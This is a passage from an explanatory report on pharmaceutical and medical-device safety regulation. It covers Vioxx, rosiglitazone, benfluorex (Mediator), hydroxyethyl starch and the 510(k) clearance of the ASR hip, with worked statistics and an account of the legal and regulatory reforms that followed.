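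Such trials can still be slow. After the Vioxx withdrawal, Pfizer funded one for Celebrex in about 24,000 patients with heart disease or a raised risk of it. The results were published in 2016, ten years after the trial began, and showed that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. More than two-thirds of the patients had stopped taking their assigned drug, which made any difference harder to detect.

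The FDA's legal powers were also weak. It could threaten to take a drug off the market, but it couldn't order a company to change the label, so it had to negotiate the wording and placement. The label changed 22 months after the agency received the VIGOR results.

More power would not have helped unless FDA officials wanted to use it. Even in September 2004, according to Graham, senior managers saw no outstanding safety problem. He blamed this partly on the agency for requiring 95% certainty that a drug was harmful before it would act. That standard protects patients when a company has to prove that its drug works, but when regulators apply it to harm, patients bear the risk until the harm is proven. Graham also blamed the FDA's structure, because the office that had approved the drug also decided how to respond to concerns about its safety.

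Merck made the delay worse. In May 2001 it issued a press release that "reconfirmed" the drug's favourable heart safety, and the FDA later reprimanded the company for playing down the VIGOR findings. One of its sales guides to handling doctors' questions was called "Dodge Ball Vioxx". In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), Topol, a cardiologist and one of Mukherjee's co-authors, wrote that Merck called each unfavourable study flawed as it appeared. Merck's chief executive defended the company at the Senate hearing where Graham testified (CNN/Money, *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing*, 2004). Merck did withdraw the drug within days of seeing the APPROVe results, without an order from any regulator.

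### What Congress changed in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) of 2007 let the FDA order label changes. When the agency learns of a new serious risk, a company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. After a limited period of discussion, the FDA can impose its own text. Without extensions or an appeal, the process should take about three months.

The Act also lets the FDA require a study after approval if there are signs of a serious risk and neither spontaneous reports nor active surveillance would be enough to assess it. Before 2007, the agency mostly had to rely on companies' promises to do such studies. The law authorised restrictions on how doctors prescribe risky drugs and required companies to post the results of many trials in a public registry.

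A company that ignores these orders faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, rising to as much as $10 million in one proceeding if it persists. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, so the maximum fine would have equalled about a day and a half of sales.

Before the Act, companies had finished fewer than half of the studies they had promised. Woloshin and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required, or companies had agreed to, in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. Some of the unfinished studies were still within their deadlines, since a long-term study can take more than six years.

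The FDA's annual reports usually describe most open studies as on schedule. That category includes studies that are not yet due to start, so it is a poor guide to how many will produce an answer. In 2015, Congress's audit office also found that the FDA's data on these studies were incomplete and out of date. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs with early evidence of benefit. For most other drugs, the FDA still sets a timetable at approval and relies on the company to keep to it.

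## What should a regulator do with a disputed signal such as rosiglitazone's?

Rosiglitazone (brand name Avandia) is a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) launched in 1999. Its sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006, according to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020). In 2007 two researchers linked the drug to heart attacks, and no trial has settled the dispute, whereas a placebo-controlled trial did so for Vioxx. In 2010 European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, while the FDA kept it on sale under tight restrictions, which it lifted in 2013.

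### A drug approved on blood sugar

Regulators approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar by making the body respond better to insulin. But doctors treat diabetes mainly to prevent the damage it does over many years. Nissen and Wolski (2007) pointed out in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* that more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes have cardiovascular causes. The trials before approval were too small to show whether the drug made those deaths more or less likely. The drug also raised LDL cholesterol and made some patients retain fluid, which can lead to heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly.

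The European Medicines Agency rejected rosiglitazone in 1999, then accepted it in 2000 and asked GSK for a long-term study of its effects on the heart, which became the RECORD trial. In 2006, before RECORD finished, GSK gave regulators a combined analysis of its other trials that suggested the drug reduced blood flow to the heart. Large observational studies suggested otherwise, and neither GSK nor the FDA warned American doctors.

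### Thirteen extra heart attacks

Nissen and Wolski found most of their data in a public registry of GSK's trials, which the company had set up after New York State sued it over another drug. They pooled 42 trials, many of them unpublished. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher (odds ratio 1.64, 0.98 to 2.74), but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

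Adding up heart attacks across the rosiglitazone trials is misleading because the trials were very different. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 controls (0.59%), which makes the drug look slightly protective. But one long trial, ADOPT, had twice as many controls as rosiglitazone patients and supplied 41 of the 72 control heart attacks, while many short trials with few heart attacks had more patients on rosiglitazone than controls. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients only with others in the same trial.

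The method they used, named after the statistician Richard Peto, starts with the number of heart attacks on rosiglitazone in each trial (O) and the number expected there if the drug made no difference (E). It then adds up the differences:

ln(odds ratio) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

V is the variance of O, a measure of how much O would vary by chance. The published interval implies that ΣV was about 36 and Σ(O − E) about 13, so the signal came from about 13 more heart attacks than expected. If doctors had reclassified two or three of the 86 heart attacks, the interval would have included 1. Most of the trials had no central panel to check the diagnoses.

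### Trials in which nobody had a heart attack

Critics objected that the analysis left out trials with no events. Suppose 200 people in a trial take rosiglitazone, 100 take a placebo, and nobody has a heart attack. O, E and V are all zero, so the trial adds nothing to either sum. It shows that heart attacks were rare in such patients, but it can't show whether the drug doubled or halved the risk.

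Statisticians can include a trial with no events in either group by adding 0.5 to each cell of its two-by-two table. If the treatment group has 200 patients and the control group has 100, the odds ratio becomes (0.5/200.5) ÷ (0.5/100.5), or about 0.5. The trial then appears to show that the treatment halves the risk, but only because the groups differ in size. A correction scaled to group size gives a ratio of 1.

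In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) reanalysed the data in several defensible ways. They found 12 more eligible trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, and included them by calculating the difference between the two groups' risks instead of a ratio.

| Analysis | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03–1.98), p = 0.03 | 1.64 (0.98–2.74), p = 0.06 |
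| The same trials plus early RECORD results | 1.35 (1.04–1.75), p = 0.02 | 1.08 (0.78–1.51), p = 0.64 |
| Only comparisons where rosiglitazone was the sole difference in treatment | Higher risk, p = 0.01 | Higher risk, p = 0.03 |
| All 54 trials, using the difference in risk | Higher risk, p = 0.06 | Higher risk, p = 0.16 |

Whether both results were significant at the usual 5% level depended on the choice of method, but the estimated risk was higher with the drug in each of these analyses. The trials without events matter more for estimating how many people the drug would harm than for deciding whether it is harmful. In one analysis, Friedrich and colleagues estimated one extra heart attack for every 476 patients treated, with a confidence interval from 244 to 10,000.

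The same difficulty affects many other drugs. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* cites a study of 500 systematic reviews, in which half of the drug safety meta-analyses included an outcome that affected fewer than 5% of patients.

### RECORD and the Medicare study

In July 2007, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased cardiovascular risk and 22 to 1 that it should stay on sale. The FDA added a boxed warning later that year, and many people expected the RECORD trial to settle the matter.

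RECORD enrolled 4,447 patients whose blood sugar was too high on one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone and the other half added the older drug they weren't already taking. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported the results after an average of 5.5 years. In the rosiglitazone group, 321 people had died of cardiovascular causes or gone to hospital with a cardiovascular problem, compared with 323 in the other group. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). Rosiglitazone therefore met the standard set in the trial's plan, which was to rule out a 20% increase.

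That result is weak evidence about heart attacks, because most of the events were something else. Heart attacks occurred in 64 people on rosiglitazone and 56 in the control group, a hazard ratio of 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63). The interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase reported in 2007. The difference in heart failure was much clearer, with 61 cases on rosiglitazone and 29 in the control group.

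RECORD was also open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. A committee that didn't know judged the suspected events, but it saw only those that local doctors had reported. Home and colleagues wrote that inspections in some countries had found no sign of biased reporting. Patients on rosiglitazone also took more statins, which prevent heart attacks, though Home and colleagues calculated that this could have lowered the hazard ratio by no more than 2%. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through patient files and found apparent heart problems in patients on rosiglitazone that the trial had not counted. In a trial meant to show that two treatments are equally safe, missed events, dropouts and changes of medicine tend to make the groups look alike, which helps the drug pass.

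In June 2010 David Graham, the FDA scientist who had studied Vioxx, and his colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of 227,571 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. The patients had started either rosiglitazone or pioglitazone, the other drug of its type on the market. Strokes were 27% more common on rosiglitazone, heart failure 25% and deaths 14%. Heart attacks were only 6% more common, and the confidence interval (0.96 to 1.18) included 1, the value for no difference.

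This study therefore gave little support to the original concern about heart attacks and raised a new one about strokes, which had been less common on rosiglitazone in RECORD. The study did not assign patients to a drug at random, and doctors who had read the 2007 warnings may have prescribed differently for their frailer patients. The comparison also could not show whether rosiglitazone was harmful or pioglitazone was protective. A regulator could still use it, because most patients who stopped one drug could take the other.

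### Two decisions on the same day

A second FDA panel met in July 2010. Twelve members voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, 17 to keep it with stronger warnings or restrictions, and three to change nothing. On 23 September the FDA and the European Medicines Agency announced their decisions.

The European agency recommended suspending all sales of rosiglitazone. Doctors in Europe had already been told not to give the drug to patients with heart failure, and the agency could think of no further restriction that would make it safe enough. GSK could have the suspension lifted if it identified a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA allowed existing users to continue if they were benefiting. New patients could have the drug only if other medicines, including pioglitazone, had failed or were unsuitable. From November 2011, they had to get it by mail order from specialist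 pharmacies.

Both agencies had much the same evidence and considered it worrying but inconclusive. They differed over who should bear the burden of that uncertainty. In Europe, GSK had to find patients who needed the drug, while in the United States doctors and patients could still decide whether the patient needed it.

The FDA's decision also ended the trial most likely to give an answer. The agency had told GSK to compare rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone and a placebo, and GSK planned to enrol about 16,000 people in a trial called TIDE. Graham and another FDA scientist believed rosiglitazone was more dangerous than pioglitazone and had argued that giving it to patients was unethical. The FDA halted TIDE after 1,332 people had joined and been followed for an average of about five months.

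### Looking at RECORD again

The FDA ordered GSK to pay for a new review of the RECORD trial, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out. Its staff searched the records for every possible death, heart attack and stroke, and doctors who didn't know which treatment each patient had received judged each case. In *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) counted 128 patients with heart attacks, up from 120 in the original analysis, but the hazard ratio barely changed, from 1.14 to 1.13 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.59).

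The re-analysis answered the suspicion that the original committee had misjudged the events it saw. It couldn't recover events that nobody had recorded, and the reviewers had enough information to classify only 45.5% of the deaths. Members of RECORD's own steering committee helped write the article. The title of Duke Health's press release, *Re-Analysis of Diabetes Drug Finds No Higher Heart Attack Risk* (2013), went beyond the evidence, since the data were compatible with a 59% increase in risk.

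The FDA lifted its main restrictions that November. By then doctors had largely stopped prescribing the drug, and they did not return to it.

GSK also began giving outside researchers access to individual patient data. Wallach and colleagues obtained such data for 33 trials with 21,156 patients, excluding RECORD. The odds ratio was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) for heart failure and 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) for heart attack. Adding 103 trials with only summary data lowered the heart attack estimate to about 1.08. Across all their methods, that estimate ranged from 1.07 to 1.30, and nearly every interval included 1. The lower figure may be due to researchers enrolling healthier patients after the 2007 alarm.

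They also compared the patient data with the summaries that earlier researchers had used. In 26 of 29 trials, the patient data contained more heart attacks than the summaries. Some of the dispute about statistical methods therefore stemmed from incomplete counts.

Rosiglitazone causes heart failure, and in RECORD it also increased fractures, mainly in women. Whether it causes heart attacks remains unresolved. A small increase in risk is more likely than none, since most of the pooled estimates are above 1, but a 43% increase now looks too high. Its effect on strokes is even less certain, because the results of RECORD and the Medicare study conflict.

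### The 2008 demand for outcome trials

In December 2008 the FDA began to expect companies developing new diabetes drugs to compare the rate of major cardiovascular events (usually cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes) in patients taking the drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

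The number of events needed depends on the limit. If the drug truly has no effect and the groups are equal in size, a trial with a 90% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of M needs about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

events. That is about 120 for a limit of 1.8 and 610 for a limit of 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 610 events take about 30,000 patient-years, or 10,000 patients followed for three years. At an assumed cost of $5,000 per patient per year, such a trial would cost $150 million.

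For that money, the trials mostly showed that new drugs did not increase heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths by 30% or more. Although they were required only to rule out harm, they also led unexpectedly to a new treatment for heart failure. A trial reported in 2015 tested empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers blood sugar by making the kidneys excrete sugar. Among 7,020 patients, those on the drug had 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths and 35% fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* describes how companies then ran trials in heart failure, with positive results for a related drug, dapagliflozin.

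But the FDA's test would probably not have stopped rosiglitazone. In RECORD, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined was 0.93, with an upper limit of 1.15, below the test's threshold of 1.3. That measure excluded heart failure, the drug's best-established cardiac harm. Large trials can still reveal such harms if researchers record them. A 2013 trial of another diabetes drug, saxagliptin, found no increase in its main measure but 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure.

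In 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, but in 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement without the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. Under the draft, companies should collect at least 4,000 patient-years of data on the new drug before approval, including data from older patients and people with heart or kidney disease. If 2% of patients had a cardiovascular event each year and the control group were the same size, there would be about 160 events, enough to rule out an increase in risk of about two-thirds but not one of 30%. The change saves companies a great deal of money, but a modest risk like the one suspected with rosiglitazone could go undetected again.

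### Acting early or waiting

A regulator that waits for proof exposes more patients to harm if the signal is real. If it acts on a false alarm, patients lose a useful drug. Statistical significance can't settle the choice, because it doesn't measure how bad either mistake would be.

Suppose rosiglitazone, if harmful, causes 210 extra heart attacks per 100,000 patients, which is about one in 476. Suppose also that removing it would do as much harm as 20 heart attacks, because some patients would do worse on other drugs. If p is the probability that the signal is real, removing the drug is better when

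p × 210 > 20

or when p is above about 10%. If there were no good alternative and the loss equalled 150 heart attacks, p would have to exceed 71%. The same evidence can therefore justify removing one drug and keeping another.

On this reasoning, Europe made the better decision in 2010. Rosiglitazone had an established risk of heart failure, a plausible risk of heart attack and no proven advantage over pioglitazone in preventing the complications of diabetes. The argument for the FDA's caution is that alternatives have risks too. In 2011 France suspended pioglitazone because of evidence linking it to bladder cancer, so some patients who had switched to it for safety had exchanged one disputed risk for another.

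Waiting is worthwhile only if better evidence is coming. By 2007 GSK had held the patient data for years, and an independent team could have begun checking the heart attack counts within months, as Nissen and Wolski requested. A blinded trial against the main alternative takes longer, and it is easiest to start before an alarm, while doctors and patients have no reason to refuse either drug. GSK began the RECORD trial early enough, but regulators argued over the result because the trial was open-label and recorded few heart attacks.

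## How did benfluorex escape action for so long, and what did Europe change?

In November 2009, ten months before Europe suspended rosiglitazone, France suspended another diabetes drug, benfluorex (brand name Mediator). The French company Servier had sold it there since 1976, and about 300,000 people took it each year, many of them to lose weight. The evidence on rosiglitazone was ambiguous, but regulators could have inferred the danger of benfluorex from its chemistry, which Servier had understood since the 1960s.

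### An appetite suppressant sold for diabetes

In the 1960s, Servier wanted a drug that would reduce appetite as amphetamine does, without its stimulant effects. *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), an investigation by the French government's social affairs inspectorate (IGAS), reports that Servier's researchers tested more than 280 molecules. Servier launched one of them, fenfluramine, in 1963 and benfluorex, sold as Mediator, in 1976. The body converts both into the same active substance, norfenfluramine. The inspectors reported that the usual doses of the two drugs produced about the same concentration of it in the blood. Benfluorex itself breaks down almost at once, so people on Mediator were in effect taking norfenfluramine.

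Norfenfluramine activates a serotonin receptor on heart valve cells. The valves can then thicken and stop closing properly, so blood leaks backwards (regurgitation). A severe leak can lead to heart failure unless a surgeon repairs or replaces the valve. The fenfluramines can also cause pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and often fatal rise in pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

Servier presented benfluorex as a supplement to dieting for people with diabetes or high blood fats. Prescrire International's *Mediator° disaster* (2024) translates parts of a later court judgment, which found that the company had decided in 1969 to stop calling the drug an appetite suppressant. The drug's effect on metabolism was still a hypothesis, but Servier already sold one appetite suppressant, and a drug for metabolic disease would sell at a higher price and be taken for longer.

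Benfluorex's connection to the appetite suppressant fenfluramine was never secret. The World Health Organization gave benfluorex a name ending in "-orex", its suffix for appetite suppressants, and Servier tried and failed to have the name changed. In 1977, the French medical journal *Pratiques* printed the two drugs' structures together and pointed out their similarity.

### The missed warnings

Most of the events in this table come from the inspectors' report.

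| Year | Warning | Response in France |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A large study links appetite suppressants, especially fenfluramines, to pulmonary arterial hypertension | The agency restricts appetite suppressants but leaves Mediator out |
| 1997 | Fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine leave the market | Mediator stays on sale |
| 1998 | Italy raises the toxicity of norfenfluramine with other European regulators | Years of discussion without a decision |
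| 1999 | Doctors report one case of valve disease and one of pulmonary arterial hypertension in people taking Mediator | The agency reclassifies the valve case as doubtful |
| 2003–2005 | Spain reports a valve case, and Servier gives up the Spanish and Italian markets | Nobody gives the French safety committees the full story |
| 2006 | France's Court of Auditors criticises the agency's silence about the Spanish exit | The agency replies, wrongly, that Mediator is no longer on sale |
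| 2007 | Most members of the national safety commission doubt that the benefits outweigh the risks | The agency drops the use for blood fats and keeps the one for diabetes |

In 1995, the health ministry banned pharmacists from making up their own preparations of 42 appetite suppressants, including benfluorex. The medicines agency didn't class benfluorex as an appetite suppressant, so pharmacists could still sell the same substance as Mediator tablets. That May, the agency opened an informal inquiry into benfluorex because it resembled the fenfluramines. Over the next ten years, a technical committee met 17 times, but the question did not reach the national commission's agenda.

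The drug's classification also affected how experts judged individual cases. French reports of pulmonary arterial hypertension had mentioned Mediator since 1989, but the patients had also taken other drugs, often dexfenfluramine. According to the judgment translated by Prescrire International, experts attributed these cases mainly to dexfenfluramine, even when a patient had taken Mediator for longer, probably because they didn't think of Mediator as an appetite suppressant.

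That made the two 1999 reports especially valuable, since Mediator was the only drug suspected in both. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn it that year. Two reports would prove little about most drugs, but regulators had already removed two drugs that exposed patients to the same substance, and Mediator had no established benefit that other treatments couldn't provide.

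The agency also knew that doctors were prescribing Mediator for slimming. Off-label uses like this, meaning uses the agency hadn't approved, made up about 20% of prescriptions. In 2007 the agency withdrew its approval of the drug for blood fats but didn't notify doctors, and the off-label share rose to about 70%. Much of that increase probably came from doctors who kept prescribing it for blood fats, rather than from more prescribing for slimming.

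### The studies that ended its sale

In 2007 Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, treated an obese patient on Mediator who later died. She began looking for other cases. The resulting study, *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010), started with 682 patients her hospital had admitted since 2003 with a leaking mitral valve, one of the heart's four valves. Of these, 636 had a recorded cause, such as a torn valve cord or rheumatic fever, and 19 had too little information to classify. The remaining 27 had no explanation and became the study's cases.

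The researchers matched each case with two patients of the same sex and similar age whose leak did have a known cause. Nurses who didn't know which group a patient was in then asked patients, relatives and family doctors about past medicines. Of the 27 cases, 19 had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54 controls:

odds ratio = (19 / 8) ÷ (3 / 51) ≈ 40.4

The cases were also heavier than the controls, more often diabetic and more likely to have taken dexfenfluramine. Adjusting for all three factors reduced the odds ratio to 17.1 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83). The interval is wide because there were only 81 patients, but even its lower end is a large effect. The three exposed controls had all first taken benfluorex after their diagnosis, so it couldn't have caused their leaks. But the study depended on old records and memories, and couldn't show how many users would develop a leak.

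France's national health insurance fund could follow a whole population of users. Weill and colleagues (2010) used its records on just over a million people with diabetes, about 43,000 of whom had received benfluorex in 2006. Over the next two years, these users were 3.1 times as likely as the others to be hospitalized with a leaking heart valve (2.4 to 4.0) and 3.9 times as likely to have a valve replaced. The risk was lower among people who had received less of the drug. The records don't include body weight, so the study couldn't adjust for it, but the Brest study had done so and still found a strong link.

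In July 2009, the national commission chose to wait for studies that would take at least another year. The insurance fund sent the agency preliminary results from its study on 27 October, and the suspension took effect on 30 November. The study used existing records, so the agency could have asked for a first version sooner.

Servier's own trial, *REGULATE*, also linked benfluorex to valve damage. Servier had hoped to show that the drug worked as well as pioglitazone, but it lowered blood sugar less. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* reports that heart scans showed new or worse valve leaks in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on pioglitazone, an odds ratio of 2.97 (1.91 to 4.63). Most leaks were mild and none caused symptoms, so the trial is better evidence that the drug damages valves than of how often it makes people ill. Servier proposed keeping Mediator on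 sale for specialists to prescribe, with regular heart scans.

### How many people died

In November 2010 the French authorities estimated that Mediator had killed about 500 people in 33 years (FACUA, *La Sanidad francesa reconoce que un medicamento para la diabetes causó 500*, 2010). By the following June, *Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011) gave a range of 500 to 2,000 deaths, based on the available studies. Fournier and Zureik (2012) later estimated that leaking valves had caused about 1,300 deaths and 3,100 hospital admissions.

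These estimates are all extrapolations. Researchers measured the extra risk among recent users and applied it to everyone who had taken the drug since 1976, although they had no comparable records for the early decades. The result depends heavily on how many patients die years after the valve damage begins. Fournier and Zureik also left out deaths from pulmonary arterial hypertension. A total of around a thousand or more is plausible, but the data don't support a precise number.

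Compensation gives a partial check on the number of people injured. Servier (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 4,513 patients had received offers totalling €287.4 million, of which €249.4 million had been paid. Those figures leave out anyone who never made a claim or couldn't prove one.

### What the inspectors and courts found

Bensadon and colleagues mainly blamed Servier, which had pressed officials for 35 years to keep the drug on sale and accept it as a diabetes treatment. They were almost as critical of the agency. Regulators decided in 1987 to remove the diabetes use for lack of evidence, and confirmed the decision in 1995. The agency changed the authorisation in April 1997, but reversed the change that June and let Servier keep the use. Officials repeatedly put off acting on their own conclusions because the company promised new studies.

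The inspectors described an overworked agency that feared lawsuits from companies and had no expert who worked out what the drug's pharmacology implied. Its successive directors never received proper information about Mediator. The inspectors also cautioned against generalising from a single drug.

In March 2021, a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception, manslaughter and causing injury. It acquitted the company of fraud and ruled that it was too late to prosecute it for obtaining its authorisation improperly. The court fined Servier €2.7 million and the agency €303,000, according to pharmaphorum's *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*. The agency, by then renamed ANSM, paid its fine and did not appeal (ANSM's *Procès en appel du Médiator* (2023)).

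The appeal court reversed both decisions in December 2023. In its summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) called the drug's effect on appetite weak but indisputable, and found that Servier had knowingly concealed it from the start. It ruled that Servier should have warned of pulmonary arterial hypertension from 1995 and of valve disease from 1997. It fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2 million and sentenced Jean-Philippe Seta, the former second-in-command, to four years in prison, three of them suspended and one to be served at home with an electronic tag. The companies also had to pay health insurers about €415.6 million, 45 times the fines, for their losses from the fraud.

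Seta admitted a "severe" error in judging the risk but denied wanting to hide it (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Procès en appel du Mediator*). He and Servier appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. In an earlier civil case, that court had ruled that a well-documented suspicion of these risks was enough to require Servier to warn patients and doctors (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator, la justice valide définitivement la responsabilité civile de Servier*).

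### What Europe changed

Most of Europe's drug safety reform was under way before the Mediator scandal, although people often describe it as a response to the scandal. The European Commission proposed the reform in December 2008, and the European Parliament approved it in September 2010, two months before the official estimate of 500 deaths. The resulting laws, Directive 2010/84/EU and Regulation 1235/2010, took effect in July 2012. The Commission also checked them against the Mediator case and found gaps, which Directive 2012/26/EU and Regulation 1027/2012 were meant to close.

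| Change | Laws of | Related failure with benfluorex |
|---|---|---|
| PRAC, the EMA's safety committee | 2010 | A European working party discussed the drug for years without result |
| Patients in every member state can report reactions directly | 2010 | Doctors seldom suspected the drug |
| Harms from off-label use count as adverse reactions | 2010 | Many people took it to lose weight |
| Regulators can order safety studies after approval | 2010 | Servier proposed a study with heart scans in 2001, but it apparently never took place |
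| The EMA publishes PRAC's agendas, minutes and recommendations | 2010 | Warnings stayed inside the agency |
| Companies must say whether they are withdrawing a drug for safety reasons | 2012 | Servier left Spain and Italy without alerting French doctors |
| A withdrawal for safety reasons automatically starts an EU review | 2012 | France went on selling the drug |

PRAC has a member from each EU country, six independent experts, and one representative each for patients and health professionals. In an urgent review, it has 60 days to make a recommendation and can hold a public hearing. Its first hearing, in 2017, was on valproate, an epilepsy drug that harms unborn children. When a company withdrew a drug over safety concerns, the 2010 laws provided for an urgent review only if a government or the Commission considered the matter urgent. The 2012 laws removed that condition.

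The automatic review still depends partly on what the company says. Servier justified leaving Spain by pointing to alternatives available there, and a company could now try to call a similar exit commercial. But the company must give its reasons, and other countries will see them, so regulators can challenge the explanation. Under these rules, the Spanish case would probably have led to a European review in 2003 or 2004, five years before the French suspension.

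In December 2011, France passed its own law, which replaced its drug agency with ANSM and required drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors and experts.

### Has the reform worked?

Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2018) examined 18 drugs that EU regulators had suspended or withdrawn for safety reasons between July 2012 and the end of 2016. The median time from the start of a review to a decision was about 205 days. By comparison, the French inquiry into benfluorex, informal at first and official from 1998, had lasted more than 14 years. Review times fell over the study period, but drugs had spent longer on the market before regulators acted. The study therefore suggests that regulators completed reviews faster, but it doesn't show that they noticed problems sooner.

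PRAC can act quickly when the harm is striking and patients have alternatives. In 2018 it reviewed daclizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, after 12 reports of serious inflammation of the brain, three of them fatal. In less than two weeks, the EMA recommended suspending and recalling the drug, though its maker had already announced it would stop selling it.

The committee's record on hydroxyethyl starch is much worse. Hospitals used it to restore blood volume in patients who were bleeding or critically ill. A 2012 trial compared it with a salt solution in 798 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After 90 days, 51% of those given starch had died or needed dialysis, compared with 43% of those given the salt solution, or about one extra bad outcome for every 13 patients. A trial of 7,000 intensive care patients found no clear difference in deaths, but more patients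 on starch needed treatment for kidney failure.

PRAC recommended suspending the starch solutions in June 2013. Manufacturers asked it to reconsider, and some doctors argued that results from patients with sepsis didn't apply to otherwise healthy patients who were losing blood during surgery. That October, PRAC let hospitals keep using starch for sudden blood loss but banned it for patients with sepsis or critical illness. Later studies of prescribing found that some hospitals were still giving it to those patients.

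In January 2018 PRAC again recommended suspension, but it can only recommend, and for nationally approved drugs the next step belongs to a group representing the member states. The group first agreed. After the Commission asked it to reconsider whether some patients needed starch, it decided to keep the solutions on sale for accredited hospitals only. Another study found that misuse continued, and PRAC recommended suspension once more in February 2022. The Commission ordered it that May, giving countries up to 18 months to comply.

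Unlike the French agency in the 1990s, PRAC had recognised the danger and published its reasoning. It also had stronger evidence, from large randomised trials, than regulators had on benfluorex in 1999. Suspension still came nearly nine years after the first recommendation, mainly because governments kept trying restrictions and then had to wait for studies to show whether hospitals followed them.

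## What has device surveillance missed?

Regulators monitor medical devices with many of the same tools as drugs, but devices are harder to follow. A manufacturer may change a device's shape, material or software every year or two. Surgeons also combine parts, and a hip cup may last well with one stem but badly with another. Results also depend on the user's skill. For example, a cup set at the wrong angle wears out faster. A patient can stop taking a tablet, but removing an implant takes another operation, so an implant model may still be failing in patients years after surgeons stopped using it.

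Software also changes often and depends on its users, so devices are a closer comparison for it than drugs are.

### Clearance by similarity

Many devices were already on sale when Congress passed the main US device law in 1976. The law let a company sell a new device by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called its predicate. This route, 510(k) clearance, usually requires no clinical trial. An FDA (2004) clearance file for a Biomet hip system lists "None provided" for both clinical and non-clinical testing.

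Congress intended high-risk devices to go through full approval, with clinical data, but let existing types of device use 510(k) until the FDA wrote new rules. At the end of 2012, 19 high-risk types could still use 510(k), including hip implants in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. The FDA ended the exception for those implants in 2016.

A predicate may have reached the market by resembling an older device, and small differences add up along the chain. Suppose each new hip implant has a ball 3% wider than the last. After 20 steps, a 28 mm ball would become a 51 mm one, although no reviewer would have compared two implants that differed by more than 3%.

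In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced DePuy's ASR XL hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some devices in such chains have left the market because they performed badly. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, unless the FDA ordered its removal or a court found it misbranded.

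### The ASR hip

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold two versions of the ASR hip implant. One resurfaced the top of the thigh bone, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint. In both, metal rubbed against metal, shedding particles that could inflame and destroy the surrounding tissue. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that nobody had tested the ASR XL in people before it went on sale.

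Australia's joint replacement registry detected the problem first. According to *Revision Risk Following Total Hip Arthroplasty in Patients With Rheumatoid Arthritis*, the registry records almost every hip replacement in the country and links each one to any later revision (a further operation on the same joint). It also matches its records to deaths, so its staff know how many implants are still in use.

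The registry's software flags an implant if its revision rate is more than twice the usual rate for its class and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the usual rate is 0.8 revisions per 100 implants per year, and surgeons have followed 100 new implants for a year. Two revisions would be more than double the expected number, but chance would produce at least two about 19% of the time. Three would be enough for a flag, because chance would produce at least three just under 5% of the time. *Data Resource Profile* explains that statisticians then adjust for differences between patients, and a panel of surgeons reviews the result before publication.

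The main events appear in a timeline from the Parliament of Australia:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | The registry reports more revisions with the resurfacing version, but the difference is not significant |
| September 2007 | Johnson & Johnson agrees to supply it only to surgeons who take further training |
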